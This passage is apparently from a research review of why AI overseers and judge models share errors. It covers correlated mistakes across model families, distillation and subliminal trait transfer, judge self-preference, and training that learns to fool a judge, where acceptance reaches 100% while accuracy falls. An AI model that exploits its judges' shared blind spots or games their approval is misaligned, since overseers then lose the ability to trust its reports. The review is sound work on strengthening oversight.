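| Nine judges, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 15 models, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| The same 15 models, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 15 open-weight models, first kind of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 15 open-weight models, second kind of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

In every row of the table, models from different families are less correlated than models from the same family, but the difference is small compared with the correlation that remains. There are also exceptions to these averages, since the three most correlated pairs among Kohli's judges were all of models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel's worth fell to 1.93 independent votes, because the best judges tended to fail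 on the same difficult items.

The 28-model committee study found no clear effect of model family on shared errors. It uses latent correlation, which treats each verdict as a hidden score crossing a threshold and estimates the correlation between the scores. This gives higher numbers than an ordinary error correlation, so for two models that are each wrong 20% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary one of about 0.37. Open-weight models from different families averaged about 0.6. On cases that the models should have rejected, pairs from the same family were less correlated, at 0.48, but they also differed in ability and in the tasks on which the researchers could measure them. Estimates adjusted for those differences were compatible with a small family effect in either direction.

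Gorbett and colleagues then tested how lower correlation affects false agreement. They paired their 15 models, which came from five families, and tested the pairs on five sets of claims. With the first kind of probe, pairing across families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second kind, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

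Part of the reason was that two families had only one model each. Those models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. The researchers repeated the comparison without them. Pairing models from different families still lowered the correlation, but it reduced false agreement by less than one percentage point with the first kind of probe and not at all with the second. About half of the false agreement was overlap expected by chance, which changing families does not reduce, so with the first kind of probe, lowering the correlation by about a fifth removed only about a tenth of the false agreement.

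False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, which is much wider than the gap between the averages. So a developer choosing a second overseer would learn much more from testing the specific pair on relevant claims than from checking who made the models.

Adding a different model is still much better than adding another answer from the same one. In the committee study, repeated votes by a single model had a typical latent correlation close to 1. Chen compared groups of three similarly accurate models with groups of three answers from the best single model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 among the different models and 0.80 among the repeated answers, and the mixed groups were more accurate by an average of 2.7 points. That advantage depended on the models being about equally accurate. When Chen formed every possible trio from the 15 models, a simple vote did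 worse on average than the trio's best member.

### Looking for shared errors without an answer key

Testing a pair of overseers normally requires an answer key, which is often missing where oversight matters most. Gorbett and colleagues devised a check that works without one, by looking for models that accept both of two contradictory claims. They built pairs of opposing claims from four of their datasets, for example by negating a statement or by calling the same film review positive and then negative. The proportion of pairs on which both models accept both claims is a guaranteed minimum for their false agreement.

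The share of false agreement that this minimum accounts for depends heavily on how the models answer. For direct yes-or-no answers, it was between 71% and 98%, depending on the dataset. But the models said yes too readily, which caused many of their errors and made those errors easy to catch. When the researchers adjusted the cutoff so that the models said yes only as often as the probes did, the range fell to between 30% and 78%, compared with between 5% and 77% for the probes.

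The check still misses consistent errors. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false after the adjustment for yes-saying, but the check could prove that only 2% to 11% were false. A low score therefore doesn't mean that shared errors are rare. The check also depends on someone writing claims that are genuine opposites, because two models that accept a pair of compatible claims may have made no mistake.

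Probes, which read a model's activations, could make the overseers' errors more independent if the activations distinguish true claims from false ones even when the model's text repeats a common mistake. With the rate of yes answers held equal, false agreement was 13.3% for the models' answers and 9.1% for the first kind of probe. Most of this drop came from the overlap expected by chance, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4% because each probe made fewer errors. The part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%, and the correlation itself was 0.25 for the answers and 0.28 for the probes, so the probes' errors were no more independent.

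The comparison favors the probes on accuracy because they were trained on claims labeled true or false, while the models answered without that help. It may also put the probes at a disadvantage on independence, because both probes in a pair were trained on the same claims. Retraining them on separate halves of the claims reduced the correlation by about 0.04 for the second kind of probe but did not reduce it for the first, and it did not change false agreement. In the main comparison, the less accurate probe in a pair disagreed with the more accurate one on only about two-fifths of the more accurate probe's errors.

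Gorbett and colleagues ranked the jointly accepted claims by how close the less certain probe came to rejecting them. In the most doubtful tenth, 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims, so a person with time to check only a few would do better to start there. A detector trained on known examples of false agreement could outperform this ranking on the kind of claim it had trained on, but on unfamiliar claims it was less reliable and sometimes worse than chance.

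### Newer models and open-ended answers

Most of these measurements use multiple-choice questions or fixed claims, and many of the models are small or several generations old. There is less evidence about newer models. The committee study includes eight models from eight providers, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its method cannot estimate a correlation for models that approve or reject nearly everything in a category, which ruled out most pairs of the strongest models. The average latent correlation was 0.78 across the ten remaining pairs for the trick questions and 0.90 across the three remaining pairs for checking facts. These averages are higher than the average for open-weight models, but they come from the few pairs that made enough mistakes to measure.

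Studies conflict on whether letting models reason before they answer makes their errors less correlated. In the committee study, the estimated correlations of 11 open-weight models fell on all four tasks when the models could work through each case first, but the changes for the eight newer models were too uncertain to interpret. In contrast, asking Kohli's nine judges to reason step by step reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.94 and made it less accurate.

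Ding compared the wrong answers of GPT-4.1 models with those of three Claude models. The two smaller Claude models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, shared wrong answers with the GPT-4.1 models more often than chance would predict, but Ding reports no such excess for Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison was exploratory, so it is weak evidence against the trend for better models to be more similar.

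*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. On average, 87% of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option. That figure appears to be the share choosing the most popular wrong option, which produces higher figures than the pairwise match rates from the leaderboards. For example, if only two models fail a question and each picks at random among three wrong options, the expected share is 67%.

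The majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. Four of the models did better alone, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. If the models had had the same accuracies but made their errors independently, the majority vote would have been right on about 98%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting provides no way to identify which one.

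There were only five questions that every model got wrong, and few of these errors look like plain misconceptions. One question referred to a document that the models never received, one was ambiguous, and another depended on a disputed legal doctrine. In the other two, the right answer was "both" or "none", but models tended to choose a more specific option. Manrique and colleagues also found that models grouped by ability more than by company. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, they counted matching correct answers as well as matching errors, so accurate models would have grouped together even if their mistakes had nothing in common, an effect that CAPA is designed to remove.

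Open-ended problems have no tempting wrong options to choose from and allow few lucky guesses. Chen tested 67 models on 330 competition problems, and all of them failed the same 5.2%. On a harder set of 298 math problems, all 67 failed the same 13, or 4.4%. On 63 difficult programming problems, graded by running each program on test cases, all 18 models tested failed the same five. Few problems defeated every model, but the models tested included some of the strongest available in mid-2026.

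Those results show that the models failed on the same problems, but not that they gave the same wrong answers. Someone who collected several solutions to a problem might well notice that they differed. A judge model that sees only one solution cannot make that comparison, and on these problems it would have to find the flaw in an answer to a question it could not solve itself.

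## Why do separately built models fail alike?

A high rate of shared errors doesn't show what causes them. A checker trained on other text might catch a falsehood that two models picked up from the same web pages, but different training text may not help when a question is simply hard. The choice of overseer therefore depends on the cause, and several causes may operate at once.

### Overlapping training text

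Developers pretrain models on large portions of the public internet, so models from different companies learn from many of the same pages. If a mistaken belief is common on those pages, models that predict the text well will reproduce it and give the same wrong answer.

Gaps in shared training text explain why models fail on the same questions better than they explain why models choose the same wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that even error-free training text leads to errors, because some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely for a model to learn them. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a base model would be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Two models trained on that text would tend to get the same people's birthdays wrong, but they would often guess different dates.

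Outsiders cannot easily measure how much overlapping training text contributes to shared errors, because developers rarely disclose what they train on. Kim and colleagues could compare models by maker, architecture, size and accuracy, but these features left about two-fifths to two-thirds of the variation in shared errors unexplained.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It lists overlapping text, similar feedback training and similar architecture as possible reasons, but its data cannot distinguish them. As in the résumé comparison, the correlations overstate how alike the models are, because every model's error includes the same outcome. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had learned from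 different sources.

### Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The simplest way is to collect the teacher's answers and train the student on them as ordinary text. A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can instead train the student to match the probability of each possible next piece of text. Companies often use distillation to make a small, cheap model from a large one. The student imitates the teacher's wrong answers along with the right ones, so two students of one teacher can inherit the same mistakes.

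Distillation can also link models from rival companies, so a checker from another company may have learned partly from the model it is supposed to check. In September 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and described increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

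Distillation can make a model more accurate but worse at checking its teacher. Suppose a teacher gets 5% of cases wrong, and a separately trained checker gets 10% wrong, independently. The checker catches 90% of the teacher's errors. Now suppose distillation cuts the checker's error rate to 6% but leaves both models wrong on the same 4% of all cases. The checker then catches only 20% of the teacher's errors.

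Student models vary in how much they inherit from their teachers. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) distilled classifiers that identify sprays of particles in physics experiments. The students inherited some of their teachers' mistakes, but distillation removed many more mistakes than it added.

Whether a model inherits another's errors also depends on the training method. In *ErrOPD* (2026), the teacher was a language model that had learned to cut lists short after the seventh item and did so in 2.25% of test samples. Students trained with one distillation method showed the same fault in about 1.5% of samples, while students trained with another showed it in none of 6,400. Both methods penalize the student for differing from the teacher, but the first weights each possible continuation by the teacher's probability and the second by the student's.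 Under the second method, a continuation to which the student gives almost no probability therefore has almost no effect on training. So even proof that one company had distilled another's model would not establish which errors the two models share.

### Similar feedback

Post-training could make models alike even if they had learned from different text. Suppose several developers hire similar raters, who tend to overlook a certain flaw when an answer sounds confident. Reward models trained on those raters' choices will give high scores to confident answers with that flaw, and reinforcement learning will make such answers more common in every developer's model. A judge model trained on similar choices may also overlook the flaw.

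There is little direct evidence that training with human feedback makes separately built models more alike. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that a single model's outputs varied less if the model was trained with human feedback. But two models could each produce less varied outputs and still differ from each other.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended questions, 25 for each item, and compared them with scores from six reward models, four judge models and 56 other language models. The models' scores matched the human average less well when people considered the answers about equally good or disagreed with each other. Some of that drop would occur with any scorer, because there is less difference to detect between answers of similar quality. The result shows that the scorers share a weakness,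 but not that training with them gives different models the same errors.

Written grading instructions can also make models look wrong together. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. On the errors where Jev was most confident, the language-model judges gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Jev and all the language-model judges also gave lower scores than the human raters on six of seven sets of graded criteria.

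However, the raters worked from each benchmark's original instructions, while the models received rubrics that the researchers wrote. If the raters followed conventions that the rubrics left out, every model that applied the rubrics literally would appear to make the same mistake. An overseer's verdicts could have the same problem even if its training had nothing in common with other models' training.

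### Shared base models and starting weights

Models adapted from one base model inherit the mistakes it acquired in pretraining. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that safety training failed more similarly in small models that shared a base. The corrected correlation between their failures was 0.985, compared with 0.814 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same recipe. Sharing only the random starting weights or only the order of the training data did not detectably increase the correlation.

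Starting weights may matter more when one model trains on another's output. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
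2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal and check whether it names cats more often than before.

In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, the share of a Qwen model's answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with different starting weights, and gave a mathematical reason why shared starting weights would help transfer.

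A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose that a small change *d* in a base model's weights turns it into the teacher. Let *J* be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the model's outputs on the number lists. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about *Jd*. If the student starts from the same base, a training step that reduces the squared difference from the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights in proportion to *JᵀJd*. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

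d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

The overlap can't be negative, so training on the numbers moves the student's weights partly in the direction that gave the teacher its preference for cats, unless that change in weights has no effect on the numbers. A student that starts from different weights has a different *J*, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

Later experiments also found no transfer between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) failed to pass preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used a teacher that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy and trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student built on the teacher's base model became better at counting letters, but one built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

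*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) then showed that a shared start is not necessary. The experiments used small models from two open research families, Pythia and OLMo, and varied what the teacher and student had in common. The table gives the share of students that preferred the chosen animal more strongly than any control student did, and how much those students' preference typically rose.

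| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
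| OLMo: different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer was by far the strongest within the same model. In Pythia, sharing only the starting weights helped considerably, but in OLMo, sharing only the training text helped slightly more. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its number lists, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage, and in a wider test a preference passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

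Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, but Tang and colleagues observed it with all the weights trained. Nief and colleagues also found that it usually weakened or disappeared when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

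In most of these experiments, one model passes another a preference for an animal, not a factual error. The effect also requires one model to train on the other's output, so it cannot explain errors shared by models that never exchanged data. But the experiments do mean that a developer who trains a checker on the supervised model's output can't keep the two models independent just by removing suspicious content from that output.

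### Similar outputs and similar internals

*Artificial Hivemind* found that different models write similar things even when many answers would be acceptable. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. They converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely the embeddings matched. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which scored 0.81, used some of the same phrases in their advertisements for iPhone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

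Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but two people writing about iPhone cases would also produce more similar text than two people writing about different subjects. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore compared responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of response pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So the models did repeat one another's ideas, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

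The river metaphor appeared in 80.5% of the responses that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models. It is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so without human answers to the same request, the models could simply be imitating people accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but didn't use them because they suspected that models had written most of them.

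Similar internal representations could explain why models produce similar answers. Kim and colleagues cite work showing that researchers can translate one model's embeddings into another's, and that different networks have consistent activations at similar depths. If two models represent a true claim and a tempting false one in nearly the same way, both may confuse them. But models that have learned the same true facts should also have similar representations. The similarity also needs a cause, such as shared text, shared feedback or the structure of the task. Jiang and colleagues say their study cannot determine which is responsible.

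### Cases that are hard for everyone

Software engineers studied shared failures long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs from one specification, and the system uses the majority's output. The method's predicted reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

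The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching did not explain the pattern.

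Some were mistakes that many people might make. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with an angle of 180 degrees or zero. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults that also appeared in other programs.

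Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how this could happen without any contact between the teams. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. For a given input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The rate at which both fail over all inputs is the average of θ(x)², which equals

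(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate at which the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes separate programs fail together more often than independent ones would.

Suppose each program fails on 0.1% of easy inputs and 30% of hard ones, and 1% of inputs are hard. Out of a million inputs, one program fails on about 3,990.

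| System | Failures if errors were independent | Failures with varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 3,990 | 3,990 |
| Two programs, both wrong | 16 | 901 |
| Three programs, majority wrong | 48 | 2,163 |

Two such programs fail together 57 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and their errors have a correlation of 0.22, even though nothing about how they were made connects them. Gorbett and colleagues measured a slightly higher correlation, 0.26, between probes on models from different families. A correlation of that size is therefore not, by itself, evidence that two models learned from the same text.

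The example also supports defenders of N-version programming, because a majority vote of three programs still fails only about half as often as one program, and requiring two programs to agree leaves fewer than a quarter of the errors undetected. Eckhardt and Lee gave a condition under which several versions are better than one despite shared failures. Knight and Leveson stressed in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only the assumption that versions fail independently, and they did not claim that the method never works.

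*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. It combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Many programs made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

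Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and the other 47 averaged only about 173. Trios whose members shared the circle mistake benefited little from voting, and the worst of these trios still failed on 419 cases. Ron and colleagues also trace some failures to an ambiguity in the specification. A more capable model would not necessarily resolve that ambiguity as intended.

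How hard an input is also depends on how the program was built. If teams build two groups of programs in different ways, the inputs that are hard for one group may be easy for the other, so that their errors are negatively correlated. For example, a program that runs code may easily catch an error that every language model tends to miss when reading the code.

### Telling the causes apart

The small-model experiments can isolate the effects of starting weights, data order, training text and distillation method because researchers controlled each of them. Comparisons of finished commercial models can't separate the effects of overlapping text, similar feedback and question difficulty, because the companies that train on the most text also tend to use extensive feedback, and all the models take the same tests. Some of the agreement may also come from test format. *Where Cross-Question Structure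 in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) compared 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended mostly on one small model, and it stayed with the letters when the answer options were reordered.

Researchers could separate the remaining causes by building models from scratch. They could split a collection of text in two, plant different false claims in each half, and pretrain several models on each. They could then train some models from each half with feedback from one group of raters, and the rest with feedback from another group whose instructions differed in a known way. Distilling more models from a common teacher would show how much sharing a teacher adds to the similarity in failures.

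If overlapping text causes shared errors, a planted claim should appear only in models trained on the half that contains it. If feedback causes them, models with the same raters should share extra errors even when their pretraining text differs. Errors common to every group would suggest that the questions are hard, but misconceptions common in human writing would probably appear in both halves and produce the same pattern. Planted claims avoid that ambiguity because the researchers know where each one came from. Open-ended questions with verified answers would also remove any effect of multiple-choice answer letters.

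Such an experiment would be affordable only with models far smaller than the ones companies use as overseers, so its results might not carry over. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides a starting point, with fifty pretraining runs of small models, including some meant to vary only the data order or only the starting weights. These controls need checking, because Tang and colleagues found that the released models meant to have different starting weights did not, so they had to train their own.

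## What happens when a model grades or trains a model like itself?

A judge model that shares another model's mistakes tends to approve them, which inflates the other model's grades or, in training, rewards the mistakes.

### Judges that favor their own answers

By 2023, researchers who used models to score chatbots had noticed that the models tended to rate their own answers highly. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether this happens because models can recognize their own writing. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarized 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with ones by another model or a person, without being told who wrote them. GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time, so the researchers averaged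 each model's confidence over both orders.

The results showed a bias even without human ratings. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with 70% confidence, then GPT-3.5 should prefer its own with 30% confidence. For every pair of models, the two figures added up to more than 100%, so at least one model in each pair overrated its own summaries.

GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. Training on examples from 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a model became at recognizing its own summaries, the more it favored them. Panickssery and colleagues treat this as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes the preference.

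Hiding which model wrote each answer doesn't remove the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than other judges ranked them. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%. One possible reason is that judges score familiar text more highly. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A judge that favors familiar text would favor its own writing, and probably that of similar models, without identifying the author.

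A judge may also rank its own answers highly because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated this from bias and found that much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate, since models that were good at a task were also good at judging it. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions the judge itself had answered wrongly. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they showed more bias toward their own answers. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the bias.

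### Judges that favor similar models

A judge may favor models that resemble it even when it isn't among the models it grades, which Goel and colleagues call affinity bias. They had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. They also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form, to measure their accuracy and similarity to each judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, with 51% correct compared with 41% for the small Qwen model.

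In a study by Goel and colleagues, all nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They could not establish that similarity caused the higher scores. Doing so would require making a model less similar to a judge without changing its abilities.

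The bias doesn't always change the result of a comparison. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, judge models were somewhat less likely to fault answers from models in their own family. Correcting for this did not substantially change how the models compared.

Shared errors can produce affinity bias even if the judge has no preference for any style. Kim and colleagues show how this happens by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. In the following example, the judge is right on two of three questions.

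| Question | Correct answer | Judge | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | D | B |
| 3 | C | D | D | C |
| True score | | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Score according to the judge | | | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

On question 3, the weaker model earns a point for making the judge's mistake, and the stronger model loses one for avoiding it. The judge rates them equally, although one is right three times as often as the other. In general,

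judged accuracy − true accuracy = (share of questions where both give the same wrong answer) − (share where the model is right and the judge is wrong)

A model weaker than its judge is seldom right where the judge is wrong, so the judge usually scores it too high. A judge that is 80% accurate would give an exact copy of itself 100% and a perfect model only 80%. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture, and underrated more accurate ones. They recommend measuring the error for each judge-model pair on questions with known answers. Without that correction, such a test is least useful for identifying a model that is better than its judge.

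### How training finds a judge's mistakes

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and the judge scores them. Training then makes the answers that score above the average for that question more likely and the others less likely.

The procedure treats a wrong answer that the judge accepts the same as a correct one. Suppose the model writes eight wrong answers to a hard problem, and the judge accepts one of them. That answer alone scores above average, so training makes it more likely. If the model writes eight correct answers to an easy problem and the judge accepts all eight, every score equals the average and the weights don't change. A judge's rare mistakes can therefore strongly influence training, especially on hard problems.

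In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen models on school mathematics with various judges that saw no answer key. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted that answer. The table shows how the smallest model did on 200 new problems before and after 150 training steps.

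| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less. But even the best judge in the table accepted more answers even though the model did not become more accurate. This small model did not detectably improve when Wang replaced the judge with the answer key, so the judge wasn't the only obstacle. A larger model gained about 5 points from the answer key but did not detectably improve with any judge.

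Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a Qwen3 model grade its own mathematics answers and trained it to favor the ones it accepted. An answer format that suppressed reasoning kept its accuracy low. After two rounds of training, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy did not widen.

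Judges that had played no part in training the model also accepted more of its wrong answers. Zhou tested a rule that accepted an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all approved it. The share of wrong answers that passed rose from 44% to 65%, on average over three runs. The increase was larger when the unanimous verdict was used as the training reward. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41% to 73% for the panel, and from 56% to 85% for a larger judge outside it.

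The damage depends on how often the model is wrong. If *a* is its accuracy, *f* the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts and *m* the share of its right answers that the judge rejects, then

judge's acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)·f − a·m

The judge can overstate the model's accuracy by at most 1 − *a*, the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason step by step and began with 84% accuracy, the judge overstated its accuracy by less than 9 points. Overstatement can be largest on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where people may also want an AI judge.

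### Choosing the best of many answers

Even without any training, keeping the answer with the highest average score can also select for errors the judges share. Suppose three judges score these answers out of ten.

| Answer | True quality | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.7 |
| Answer with a flaw that only Judge 1 misses | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 6.3 |
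| Answer with a flaw that every judge misses | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8.3 |

Averaging the judges' scores keeps Judge 1's mistake from deciding the result, but the answer with the flaw that every judge misses still wins. The more answers the system generates, the more likely it is to produce one with such a flaw. If one answer in a hundred has one, a batch of ten has about a 10% chance of containing at least one flawed answer, a batch of 100 about a 63% chance, and a batch of 500 more than a 99% chance.

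Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on how much a search can exploit the judges' errors. Let *v* be the variance of the panel's average error across possible answers to one question, and suppose that large errors are no more common than on a bell curve with that variance. If the system chooses the best of *K* answers, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by, on average, no more than

√(2v · ln K)

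plus any leniency that applies equally to every answer. On average, the winner is worse than the best available answer by no more than twice the square root.

The limit rises slowly as the search grows. Adding judges lowers it, but only by reducing the individual part of *v*, so the shared part remains. For example, suppose the shared error and each judge's individual error both have a variance of 1. With one judge and 100 answers, the limit is about 4.3 points. With an unlimited number of judges it falls to about 3.0, but searching 10,000 answers brings it back to 4.3. The proof also assumes that the spread of the errors stays the same during the search, which may not hold once a model trains on the judges' scores.

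In their own test, Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The answers came from a weak model that was right only 3% of the time, and 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. Choosing the answer with the highest average score from the judges gave a correct one on only 10% of the problems. Using five judges was better than using one by about 3 points, and no more elaborate way of combining their scores clearly beat the average. Zhou found a similar problem in programming. Choosing a judge's favorite among 16 programs, instead of taking a single one, raised the share that passed their tests only from 27% to 29%. The judge's overestimate of that share grew from 20 points to 59.

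### Which errors a student learns from its judge

A trained model does not copy every mistake its judge makes. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes 814 training runs in which small models learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned half a point, and a rejected answer earned nothing. When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the student usually memorized it for that question alone. Judges accepted their own students' wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on the training questions but only 3 on new questions.

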